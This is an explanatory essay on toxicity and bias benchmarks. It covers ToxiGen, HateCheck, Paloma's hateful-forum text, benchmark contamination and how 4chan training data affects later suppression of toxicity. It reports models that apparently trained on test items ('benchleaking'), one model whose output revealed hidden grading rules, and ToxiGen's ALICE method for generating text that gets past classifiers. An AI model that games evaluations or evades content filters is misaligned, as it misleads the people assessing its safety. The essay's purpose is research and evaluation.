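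Using one fixed wording per stereotype is still risky. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) starts from the SHADES stereotypes and uses about ten wordings of each, 1,960 in English alone. The model, the language, the type of bias and their combinations together explained only about 35% of the variation in its bias measure. The rest came from the individual stereotypes, their wording and noise, so a result from one wording may not hold for another.

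### Does the test create what it measures?

A critic can accept all this and still object that toxic prompts provoke the toxicity they are used to measure. In the GLaM tests, the toxicity of a model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of its prompts. A base model's task is to continue the text it receives, so a rude continuation of a rude opening partly reflects skill at that task. Results on toxic prompts are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves on other prompts.

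Toxic prompts test only whether a model will continue abuse that someone else has started. Developers of assistants need to know this because some of their users will start it. Results on harmless prompts are better evidence of the model's own tendency to produce abuse.

A benchmark with only harmless prompts can still depend on offensive text. RealToxicityPrompts has about 77,000 harmless openings and 22,000 toxic ones, but half of the 100,000 full sentences they came from scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. At least 27,000 of the harmless openings therefore came from toxic sentences whose second half Gehman and colleagues had cut off. They found openings that tend to lead to abuse by collecting sentences that had turned abusive.

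There is a better way to test models for stereotypes than giving them offensive text. *StereoTales* (2026) objects that SHADES and similar catalogues test only whether a model recognises stereotypes that someone has already listed. It instead has models write freely and looks for patterns in how they portray people, using 79 attribute values such as particular religions or genders. The prompts don't need to contain a stereotype, and the method can find stereotypes that no researcher thought of. However, it can't show how a model reacts when a user asserts a stereotype and expects agreement.

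Open-ended tests also help detect hidden bias. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models that appear unbiased under explicit evaluation can retain biased associations. Showing such a model a stereotype directly may therefore not reveal its bias.

A test needs inputs that reveal the behavior it measures, but those inputs don't always have to be offensive. Researchers need abusive text to study how a model responds to abuse, but they can often study how it tends to describe things without it.

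### Two laboratories and an asterisk

Suppose two labs test the same detector on the same thousand posts. Lab A uses the posts as people wrote them, while Lab B replaces the first vowel of every slur with an asterisk to spare its staff. Lab A reports that the detector catches 66% of the hateful posts, and Lab B reports 80%.

The detector is the same, so the asterisks account for the whole difference. They could have raised the score, because an asterisk in the middle of a word is a sign that the word is obscene. They could also have lowered it, because the detector processes text as tokens, and the masked word breaks into different tokens that may have been rare in the detector's training data. Lab B can't tell which effect is larger, or whether they cancel out, unless it also runs the detector on the unmasked posts.

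Masking slurs can also distort tests of models that generate text. Newspapers and academic articles often mask slurs, while people who use them to hurt someone usually don't. A prompt with a masked slur therefore resembles a report about abuse, and the model may continue it in a reporter's style. Lab B would then record a low toxicity score and learn little about how the model responds when a user types the word in full.

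The text in a benchmark should match what the model will process in use, so Lab A's version isn't right for every setting. People misspell slurs deliberately to get past moderation, and the altered version is the better test for a platform full of such posts.

Five of HateCheck's tests contain hateful text with altered spelling, which gives some idea of the size of the effect. Perspective caught between 68% and 89% of these cases, compared with 96% to 100% of explicit hatred and threats in normal spelling. It did worst when digits replaced letters. Detection fell further for the two classifiers that Röttger and colleagues trained, one of which caught only 38% of cases with spaces between the letters. These gaps are large, but they measure the effect of spelling only roughly because the sentences differ from test to test.

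Replacing every slur with the same neutral placeholder would lose more information than censoring it with an asterisk. Testers could no longer tell whether a detector catches one slur but misses another, and reclaimed uses would be hard to recognise.

Milder wording can also change the correct answer. HateCheck labels a statement calling artists parasites as harmless because artists are not a protected group, but it labels the same statement about immigrants as hate speech. Someone who softens the test by choosing a less sensitive target, such as artists, therefore removes the hate speech that a model is supposed to detect.

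Masking works well for human readers, though. Röttger and colleagues masked slurs in their article but left them intact in the test data. A laboratory can likewise mask slurs on its staff's screens while giving the model the original text. This addresses much of Lab B's worry, except where people have to judge the exact words.

### Machine-written hate

The case against machine-written substitutes is less clear. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half from toxic prompts and half from harmless ones. They wanted implicit hate, which is hard to find by searching because it contains no slurs or swear words, and 98.2% of the statements contained neither.

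They made each prompt by listing example sentences about a group, and GPT-3 continued the list with a similar sentence. For about 14,000 of the statements they added a method called ALICE, which sets the language model against a toxicity classifier. At each step it chooses the next token by a weighted sum:

0.5 × log p(token, according to the language model) + 0.5 × log p(desired label, according to the classifier)

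Given a toxic prompt, the method looks for text that follows the toxic examples but that the classifier labels "harmless". It also uses harmless prompts to look for harmless text that the classifier mislabels as toxic.

Most raters thought a human had written 90.5% of a sample of 792 machine-generated statements, so the text is realistic enough to fool people. Generated text also corrects an imbalance in human-written data. In one earlier collection, more than 93% of the posts mentioning Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier trained on it could learn to treat any mention of them as a sign of toxicity. A generator can produce equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about every group, a balance that text from the web doesn't have.

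The best evidence on whether machine-generated text can substitute for human-written text comes from Hartvigsen and colleagues, who trained HateBERT, an existing abuse classifier, on the statements they had generated. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Training raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.96 on the human-checked part of ToxiGen. On three sets of human-written text, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71, 0.60 to 0.67 and 0.47 to 0.66.

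Training on machine-written hate helped the classifier find human-written hate. But the machine-written set would have been a badly misleading test, because a developer who saw only the score of 0.96 would think the problem nearly solved, while the classifier still ranked about a third of human-written pairs wrongly. Part of the gap arises because the training and test statements came from the same generator and similar prompts. People also labelled the human-written sets differently. Statements from a generator the classifier had never seen might make a fairer test.

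A second weakness is that ToxiGen labels most statements by their prompt, assuming that toxic examples produce toxic text. For statements generated without ALICE, raters agreed with the label for 95.2% of the harmless prompts but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. With ALICE, agreement for toxic prompts fell to 40.3%, partly because the method steers away from obvious toxicity. Anyone who uses the full dataset as an answer key will therefore mark some correct answers wrong. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (2024) argues more broadly that fairness benchmarks still need human annotation, although its own datasets were tested only on English models of up to seven billion parameters.

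Generating toxic text with a model still requires collecting real abuse. The toxic prompts began with human-written sentences from hate forums and Reddit, and people then read many of GPT-3's answers to choose the best examples. The method produces many examples from a small amount of collected hate, so it reduces people's exposure to abuse but doesn't eliminate it.

Translation is a substitute too, and it has similar limits. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the detector tests to ten languages, but it had to drop reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) avoids the problem by translating only search terms, which it uses to find posts that Reddit users wrote in English, Spanish, French and German. It builds 12,000 test items from these posts. The items keep their native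 wording but differ between languages, so a gap in scores might come from the language or from the posts.

### Paloma: predicting text from hateful forums

In Paloma, a model only predicts text, rather than writing, classifying or choosing between sentences as in the tests so far. Magnusson and colleagues assembled about 124 million tokens and used existing labels, such as the name of a subreddit or an academic field, to divide them into the 546 domains. 4chan, Gab and the manosphere forums contribute about two million tokens each, half for validation and half for testing.

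Other researchers had collected the 4chan, Gab and manosphere datasets to study the communities behind them. The 4chan threads date from 2016 to 2019 and the Gab posts from 2016 to 2018. The manosphere collection runs from 2006 to 2019 and combines eight independent message boards with 56 subreddits. AI2's *Dataset Card for Paloma* describes their purpose in the benchmark as characterising a model's exposure to the social settings in which toxic language arises, and limits the intended use to measuring the probability a model assigns to text from a given domain.

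The measure is perplexity, e^(−ℓ/T), where ℓ is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities and T is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a post probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −2.30 and −1.61, which add up to −5.99. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 1.50, and e^1.50 is about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens.

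T would differ between models that split text into different tokens, so Paloma compares them in bits per byte instead, −ℓ/(B ln 2), where B is the length of the text in bytes. If the four tokens above took up 20 bytes, the result would be 0.43.

Perplexity is useful for comparing training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained six one-billion-parameter models on six different corpora, keeping the design the same and the amount of text about the same so that differences in fit would come from the data. As training went on, the model trained on mC4 got worse at predicting one kind of text while improving on another. They suspect that a content filter had removed words common in discussions of dating and sexuality. Perplexity can show that a filter has removed more than abuse, which a toxicity score can't.

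A model with low perplexity on hateful posts may never write one, because each probability in the perplexity formula is calculated with the real post up to that point as input. A model that gives a slur a probability of 0.2 after a page of abuse may give it a probability of one in a million after a question about cooking. To write the post unprompted, the model would first have to generate the page of abuse.

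Post-training also changes what a model writes, often without removing its knowledge of what such posts look like. Similarly, a moderator who has read 4chan for years could predict many of its sentences but would never write that way. This knowledge also helps a model to recognise hate speech, so a developer who wants a good detector may want low perplexity on these sources. High perplexity on 4chan doesn't show that a model is safe either, because the model can still be abusive in a different style.

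Magnusson and colleagues leave 4chan, Gab and the manosphere forums out of their headline comparison of the six models and report them separately. This seems right, because lower perplexity counts as better in that comparison, and including these sources would have given better scores to models trained on more 4chan-like text.

Paloma also warns that perplexity on the three sources is closely related to document length. It treats each Gab post as a separate document, so the model has little context and perplexity is high. It joins the 4chan and manosphere posts into long threads, and perplexity is lower because earlier posts help to predict later ones. The higher perplexity on Gab therefore doesn't show that its kind of hate is harder for models to predict than 4chan's.

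Hateful words also have very little effect on the result. If the last token in the example above were a slur and its probability fell from 0.2 to 0.002, perplexity would rise from 4.5 to 14, but in a thread of a thousand tokens, the same drop on one token would raise perplexity by less than half a percent. Magnusson and colleagues found that about 5% of the strings in a model's vocabulary, mostly very common ones, account for roughly half of the total prediction error. The 4chan documents also include metadata about each post, and predicting it well lowers a model's perplexity too.

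A comparison of model rankings gives further reason to doubt how much the fringe sources add. Magnusson and colleagues ranked six models by perplexity on each source and compared these rankings with results on eight ordinary tasks, such as science questions. On every task, the correlations for 4chan and the manosphere forums are identical to those for Dolma, a general corpus, so all three sources almost certainly put the models in the same order. With only six models this could be a coincidence, but in this comparison the hateful text added no information about the ranking beyond what ordinary text provided.

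Measuring particular words would serve the stated purpose more directly than one number for a whole forum. Paloma's software records the average log probability a model gives to each string in its vocabulary, so a researcher could compare two models' averages for a given slur, as long as the slur is a single token.

### Weighing the benefit against the harm

The benefit is largest where a benchmark reveals a failure that people can fix. HateCheck found that Perspective wrongly flagged about 84% of replies that quoted hate to denounce it. This error silences the people moderation is supposed to protect, and only text containing hate could have exposed it. The harm was small by comparison, since ten trained annotators checked a few thousand short sentences.

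A benchmark is less useful when its scores are hard to interpret. If faulty pairs could account for most of a model's apparent bias, the benchmark has burdened the people who wrote and checked the stereotypes, and the groups those stereotypes describe, while producing little knowledge. Critiques like the one by Blodgett and colleagues therefore bear on the ethics of a benchmark as well as its accuracy. A benchmark also becomes less useful as models and scorers change, while its offensive text stays in circulation.

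Publication can help people who want to spread hate. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their methods to generate it in bulk, but reply that ignoring the risk does not remove it. That is true, but releasing working code makes misuse easier than describing the risk would. Their generation method, ALICE, also produces text that gets past filters. 26.4% of its sentences fooled the classifier it targeted, compared with 16.8% of sentences generated without it. Their stronger argument is that the same statements improve detectors.

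Magnusson and colleagues have a better reply for Paloma. They argue that its fringe text is a small random sample of datasets that are already public, so anyone with bad intentions would go to the originals. But this addresses only misuse, and the sample still makes another copy of people's posts and names without giving them a say. The reply also doesn't apply to benchmarks such as ToxiGen and CrowS-Pairs, which introduced new offensive text.

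Some makers restrict access instead. SHADES, according to FBK Magazine, is available only on request because of its sensitive content.

Developers could also reduce harm by collecting fewer examples. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points with 100,000 prompts and about one point with 10,000, and very few decisions depend on that difference. Gehman and colleagues themselves used only 10,000 prompts for one method that was slow to run. HateCheck, by contrast, has too few reclaimed slurs. It contains only 81, so the margin of error on Perspective's 28.4% result is about ten points, and more would be worth collecting.

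## When benchmark text ends up in training data

If offensive text from a benchmark gets into training data, it can make the benchmark's scores unreliable, because the model may be remembering the test items. It can also change the model, which learns to predict the abuse it trains on. Either harm can occur without the other. Training on a labelled copy of HateCheck would ruin HateCheck as a test, but might make the model better at recognising hate speech. Training on 4chan posts that are in no benchmark wouldn't invalidate any scores, but could still affect how the model writes.

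Running a test causes neither harm. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, but testing leaves them unchanged, however much offensive text the prompts contain. The text in a prompt affects only the model's answer to that prompt.

### How test items reach training data

Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, comes from how people handle a benchmark before or after running it. Web crawlers collect published test files. Nangia and colleagues warn against training on CrowS-Pairs, but the warning only works if someone reads it. Canary strings, encryption and hidden test sets make accidental collection less likely.

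A developer who excludes a benchmark's original file may still collect a copy from elsewhere. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. Benchmarks with restricted access can also leak, for instance when developers merge datasets or train one model on another's output.

Benchmark text can also enter training data through logged prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, points out that people type benchmark questions into chatbots, and that later models can be trained on these conversations.

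Test results can also influence a model that never trains on a test item. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how AI2 turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants, choosing the training data largely by benchmark results. The team trained the largest model with three random seeds, which gave average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and kept the best run. Some of that lead is probably luck, so the chosen run's score is likely a little too high. As a check, the team also kept a separate set of evaluations that it didn't use during development.

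A developer who chooses a toxicity filter by its Perspective score runs the same risk, even if no test prompt has entered the training data.

### Looking for test items

Researchers who have access to the training data can search it for the test items. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the 2020 GPT-3 paper as one of the first to highlight contamination of pretraining data. The GPT-3 paper looked for n-grams shared by the test items and the training data. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens.

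Under AI2's rule for Tulu 3, a token in a test item counts as matched if it belongs to an eight-token run that also appears in a given training prompt. The item counts as overlapping if more than half of its tokens match that one prompt, so a shared run of 11 tokens is enough for a 20-token item. AI2 treated a training dataset as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any evaluation's items.

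This method catches a maths problem that differs only in its numbers, but it can miss a paraphrase. The team also tried comparing texts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject.

Elazar and colleagues searched four pretraining corpora available in 2023 for 82 test sets, counting an item as found only if all of its input fields appeared in one document. Fifteen sets had at least 5% of their items in one of the corpora, and one corpus, RedPajama, contained every item of COPA, a test of causal reasoning. They report that the other 67 sets did not appear.

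For most commercial models, outsiders can't search the training data and have to look for signs in the model's behaviour:

- Unusually low loss on the test items. Loss is the average prediction error from which perplexity is calculated. Low loss may mean that the model has seen the items, or only that they are easy to predict, as HateCheck's short template sentences probably are.
- Completion of an item from its first half. This is good evidence when the ending is surprising, but weak evidence when the first half gives the rest away.
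- A fall in accuracy on newly written items of the same kind. The new items may also be harder than the old ones.
- A preference for the published order of the items. If a model finds that order more probable than a random shuffle, it has probably seen the file, because skill at the task wouldn't help. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, mentions tests of this kind that come with exact guarantees on false positives.
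- Reproduction of test items that were nowhere in the input. This is the most direct evidence, because the model had nothing to complete or copy.

### Benchleaking: base models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study from the research group GAIR, looks for reproduced items. It defines "benchleaking" as the presence of a benchmark's test items in training data. "Benchmaxxing" means tuning a model towards a benchmark without using those items, for instance by training on similar questions.

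The researchers tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model naturally continues with more questions in the same format, and these should be new. The researchers compared these questions with the test set, excluding any items in the prompt. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its options or context, and the reference answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not count paraphrases.

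| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge), leaked | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
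| Average score on all 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling of "example". MiMo reproduced the same misspelling. This is very hard to explain unless the test was in the training data.

The last row of the table gives the researchers' Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked item wrong. This moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it measures how much of a score comes from leaked items, not how able the model is. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66 because only 3.7% of the items were not leaked, and the model may well have been able to solve many of the leaked ones without having seen them.

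In the published figures, ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked GPQA items right and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the whole test, so the leak probably explains most of ERNIE's lead. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE got 99% of the leaked items right and 97% of the others, so the leak may have made little difference. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the leaked items may have been easier, and the others may also have been in the training data.

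The strict matching rule also misses some leaks. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but often different reference answers. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions in full, yet only 6.1% of the benchmark's items counted as leaked. The researchers also warn that finding no matches does not prove that training data was clean.

The method can give false alarms, as it does on WinoGrande. The benchmark's items come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other. Each of the four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the items, but the researchers don't count this as evidence of leaking. HateCheck would have the same problem, because a model given a template sentence about one group could easily write the versions about the other six.

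The study found weaker signs of leaking in post-training. It tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 63 tasks graded by hidden rules. On 9 of them, the model's output while solving the task included rules that weren't in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When researchers asked the model to list its instructions for a task on writing a harmony in the style of Bach, its answer included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. These ranges are fairly standard in music teaching, so this example could be an informed guess, but the difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing.

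The researchers also replicated a test that makes small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are consistent with benchmaxxing, but they don't show that either model trained on the test items.

### How much exposure changes a score

A model that reproduces a test item was probably trained on it, but this doesn't show how much the training raised its score. Singh measured the increase directly by controlling which answers a model was trained on.

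He created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made the correct one impossible to work out from the task. A model that hadn't seen the answer key could only guess, so it would be right about 25% of the time. For each model and programming language, he trained two adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change how a model behaves. One adapter learned the answers to half of the tasks and the other learned the rest. Every task therefore had one result from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't, so the difference couldn't come from some tasks being easier.

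Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points across two models and two programming languages. The largest rise was from 25.0% to 35.7%. The smallest was from 24.8% to 28.1%, although each answer had appeared 64 times in the training data. The size of the effect depends partly on Singh's choice to reduce the adapters' strength for the test, so the direction is more informative than the size.

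Exposure still raised scores by 3.21 to 10.31 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and by 2.80 to 5.60 points when he changed their structure but kept the underlying problem. A toxicity benchmark with new wording but the same answers could therefore still give inflated scores.

### Evidence on toxicity, bias and safety tests

All 20 benchmarks in the Benchleaking study test capabilities such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, not toxicity, bias or safety. The 96% figure therefore does not directly apply to RealToxicityPrompts or CrowS-Pairs. There is little direct evidence on tests of this kind.

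The best evidence of this overlap comes from *Tulu 3*. AI2 compared its safety evaluations with WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and removed 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations (roughly 13,000) because they overlapped. It also removed 0.7% of one safety-training dataset and 1.1% of another. The overlap with WildChat doesn't prove that users typed in test items, because users and test makers could both have copied prompts that people share online for getting around safety rules.

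Training on such a conversation could still distort a safety score. If ChatGPT had refused the request, the new model would learn to refuse that prompt and might pass the test without becoming more cautious in general. AI2 didn't report how much the overlap would have raised its safety scores.

Researchers often can't check whether a model was trained on text from a bias test. *On The Role of Reasoning in the Identification of Subtle Stereotypes* (2023) evaluated models on StereoSet, a widely used test of stereotyping, and couldn't rule out that they had trained on parts of it, because their training data wasn't public. This uncertainty is not evidence that the models had seen the test.

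RealToxicityPrompts has a more specific problem, because Gehman and colleagues took its sentences from OpenWebText, a public replica of the corpus OpenAI used for GPT-2. A similarity search found that the two corpora overlap by about 29%, with at least 2.3 million documents in both. GPT-2 may therefore have trained on many of the prompts with their original endings, and a model trained on OpenWebText may have trained on nearly all of them.

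Remembering the original text improves the result on a knowledge test, but here it could make a model look worse on harmless prompts and better on toxic ones. Toxicity was usually confined to one half of each sentence, so a model that remembered the ending would often continue a harmless opening with toxic text and a toxic opening with harmless text.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the main results, though. GPT-1 had trained only on books, yet 60% of the harmless prompts led it to write something toxic at least once in 25 attempts, compared with 48% for GPT-2. The prompts also average only about 12 tokens, which gives a model little context for recalling memorised text. But memorisation increases with model size and with the number of copies of a text in the training data, so it is worth checking again before using these prompts to compare large recent models.

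### Paloma's decontamination rule

Contamination affects perplexity tests directly, because any text a model has trained on becomes easier for it to predict. Paloma's designers therefore ask developers to remove overlapping documents before training. This is called decontamination, and Magnusson and colleagues did it for the six models they trained:

1. Split the benchmark and the training documents into paragraphs at line breaks.
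2. Ignore paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens, and those containing only punctuation, spaces and emoji.
3. Look for training paragraphs that exactly match a benchmark paragraph.
4. Remove the whole training document if any paragraph matches.

The search uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that records a few numerical fingerprints of each paragraph. It catches every exact copy but occasionally flags a paragraph that isn't a copy. The search time grows with the amount of text, and the method is far faster than comparing every training document with every benchmark document.

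The rule removed between 0.002% (in mC4) and 2.753% (in The Pile) of documents, so the loss of training data was small. Magnusson and colleagues point out that it is most likely to remove long documents that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. They advise caution in applying the rule to models that people will use. The rule would also remove a news report that quotes a 4chan post in a separate paragraph.

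The 13-token minimum avoids chance matches between common phrases, but it works poorly for forum posts. A ten-word Gab post can be pure abuse, and the rule would leave every copy of it in the training data. Changing one word in a longer post would also prevent a match.

Even if the rule worked perfectly, it would protect only the benchmark's scores. It removes copies of the posts in Paloma's sample but can leave other posts from the same forums in the training data. Developers who want less abuse in that data need a filter for abuse.

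### How much toxic text a benchmark adds

Suppose a developer skipped decontamination and trained on all of Paloma's fringe text. The 4chan, Gab and manosphere samples contain about 6 million tokens together, and each of Magnusson and colleagues' models trained on about 150 billion:

6,000,000 / 150,000,000,000 = 0.00004, or 0.004%

Mendu and colleagues estimate that 0.2% of Common Crawl pages promote hatred or violence. If those pages are of average length, a 150-billion-token sample of Common Crawl would already contain about 300 million tokens of such text, or 50 times as much as the three samples.

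Experiments on the effects of toxic pretraining data use much larger amounts. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models pretrained on data containing 0% to 25% 4chan text, in steps of five percentage points. Even the 5% share was 1,250 times Paloma's. One accidental copy of the benchmark would therefore be very unlikely to change a model's general behaviour, although it could still spoil the perplexity scores on those three sources. A hundred copies would raise the share to 0.4%, which makes an effect on general behaviour harder to rule out.

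The same text is a bigger concern in fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset. In a fine-tuning set of 50 million tokens, the 6 million fringe tokens would make up 12%, or 3,000 times their share of the pretraining run. Fine-tuning also comes late, so there may be little later training to offset its effects. If the posts appear as the assistant's replies, the model learns to give them as answers, whereas in pretraining they are one kind of web page among many.

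A modest share of fine-tuning data can strongly affect one kind of behaviour. In Tulu 3, safety examples made up about 12% of the 939,344 fine-tuning prompts. Leaving them out lowered the smaller model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 but barely changed most of its other scores. In *DATE-LM* (2025), adding a small proportion of unsafe examples to otherwise harmless training data raised the rate of unsafe answers in all nine comparisons, by between 4 and 24 percentage points.

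### Test and preference data used for the wrong purpose

Test items can also enter training inside a dataset that developers reuse for convenience. UltraFeedback, a collection used in post-training, contained items from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists this overlap along with WildChat's. AI2 used a version of UltraFeedback without the overlapping items, but a developer who used the original would have unintentionally trained on part of the test.

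UltraFeedback is preference data, which pairs a better answer to a prompt with a worse one. Anthropic's hh-rlhf is a well-known dataset of the same form. Such data often needs to include offensive answers, because a model can't learn to avoid them from polite examples alone. Whether this is safe depends on the training method. Leaving out some scaling terms, the two main methods try to increase these quantities:

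- Preference training: log P(better answer) − log P(worse answer)
- Ordinary fine-tuning: log P(answer)

The effect of abusive text in preference data depends on whether training uses the preference labels. In preference training, an abusive answer labeled as worse becomes less probable relative to the better one. If a developer discards the labels and fine-tunes on both answers, the model learns to write the abuse. Keeping only the better answers removes much of the danger, but not all of it, because an annotator who had to choose between two offensive replies would still have labeled one as better.

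## What models learn from toxic text

Whether abusive text teaches a model to write abuse depends partly on the training method, as preference data shows. It also depends on what the model acquires from the text. There are three possibilities:

- It can learn to recognise toxicity, meaning to tell toxic text from harmless text. Researchers test this by asking the model to label examples, or by training a small classifier on its internal numbers.
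- It can acquire a tendency to produce toxicity. Researchers test this by giving the model prompts and scoring what it writes.
- It can learn biased associations, such as a link between a religion and violence. Researchers test this by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, or by asking questions about people from different groups.

A model can recognise abuse, write it, or make stereotyped associations without doing the others. For example, a good hate speech detector recognises abuse but writes none, and a model trained only on courteous encyclopedia articles can still associate engineering with men.

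Many safety experiments measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, rather than how often it produces toxic text. These tests count polite instructions for committing fraud as a failure, although nothing in them is toxic, and a refusal full of insults as a success. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about toxicity.

### Early evidence from web corpora

Besides testing models, Gehman and colleagues looked for the source of toxic output by analysing two large web corpora, including GPT-2's training data. Toxic web pages are a plausible cause, but they did not pretrain GPT-2 again without those pages, so they couldn't say how much of its toxic output the pages caused. Web pages also don't explain the results for GPT-1, which was trained only on books and did even worse on harmless prompts. Novels contain plenty of swearing and threats, so a corpus without web pages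 can still be toxic.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect by pretraining models on differently filtered data. Filtering out toxic text made models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. According to the summary in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, it also lowered performance in most areas of question answering. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of data choices like this one but didn't eliminate them.

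Because of this trade-off, the right amount of filtering depends on the product. For a moderation tool, recognizing toxic text matters much more than avoiding it in unprompted output, while the reverse is true for a story-writing app. Filters can remove useful text along with the abuse, so the loss in question answering may be avoidable. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic text instead of deleting it greatly reduced toxicity, with a negligible effect on other tasks.

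### Adding 4chan to the training data

Most base models now go through post-training before anyone uses them, so their toxicity at the end of pretraining may not matter much. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by four Harvard researchers, therefore measured toxicity after attempts to suppress it. They hypothesized that toxicity can be suppressed cleanly only if the model has a clear internal representation of it, and that filtered data contains too little toxic text to produce one.

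As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so they can strengthen or weaken the concept by pushing the activations along that direction. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, however, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers call this overlap entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, then

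entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j.

A value of 0 means a concept's direction is independent of all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. If the directions for toxicity and medicine overlap by 0.5, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them half a unit along the medical direction, which could damage the model's writing about medicine.

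They first tried the idea on a toy model with only four dimensions, which had to learn 12 short sequences from three sources. Twelve directions can't all be independent in four dimensions. Even in the best arrangement, at least one pair overlaps by

√((12 − 4) / ((12 − 1) × 4)) ≈ 0.43.

When one source supplied little of the training data, its sequences were more entangled than those from the other sources. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. The researchers reasoned that toxicity in a filtered corpus is like the rare source.

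The researchers then trained language models with the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They used C4 as the clean text and 4chan as the toxic text. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% across six mixtures and trained a model on each mixture twice. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so differences between the models could not be caused by seeing less clean text.

When the researchers asked the models to label statements from ToxiGen, the models recognized toxicity steadily better as the share of 4chan in their training data rose. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on each of the model's 384 attention heads, which are components that combine information from different words. With 25% 4chan, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average than with none. The gain was small but statistically significant (p = 0.0002),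 and probes on more heads reached unusually high accuracy. General knowledge barely changed. Models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

Production also increased. Without any attempt at suppression, the models wrote more toxic text as the 4chan share rose from 0% to 20%.

### Suppressing toxicity afterwards

The researchers' main method of suppression was inference-time intervention, also called steering. It leaves the model's weights alone. While the model writes, the method pushes the activations of selected heads away from toxicity, in this case 30 heads at three strengths. The researchers used 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, scored the output with Perspective from 0 to 100, and measured the damage to the model by its prediction error on ordinary web text. Converted to perplexity, their results for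 the clean model and the model with 10% 4chan are:

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
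| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but when both were steered equally, it was less toxic at every strength. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and rose with larger shares, though it stayed below the clean model's.

According to the researchers, a model that trains on 4chan learns to predict such posts, so it writes more like them when nothing prevents it. They say the same training also gives the model a clearer toxicity direction, so pushing along that direction removes more of the toxicity. They don't explain why the benefit shrinks above 10%.

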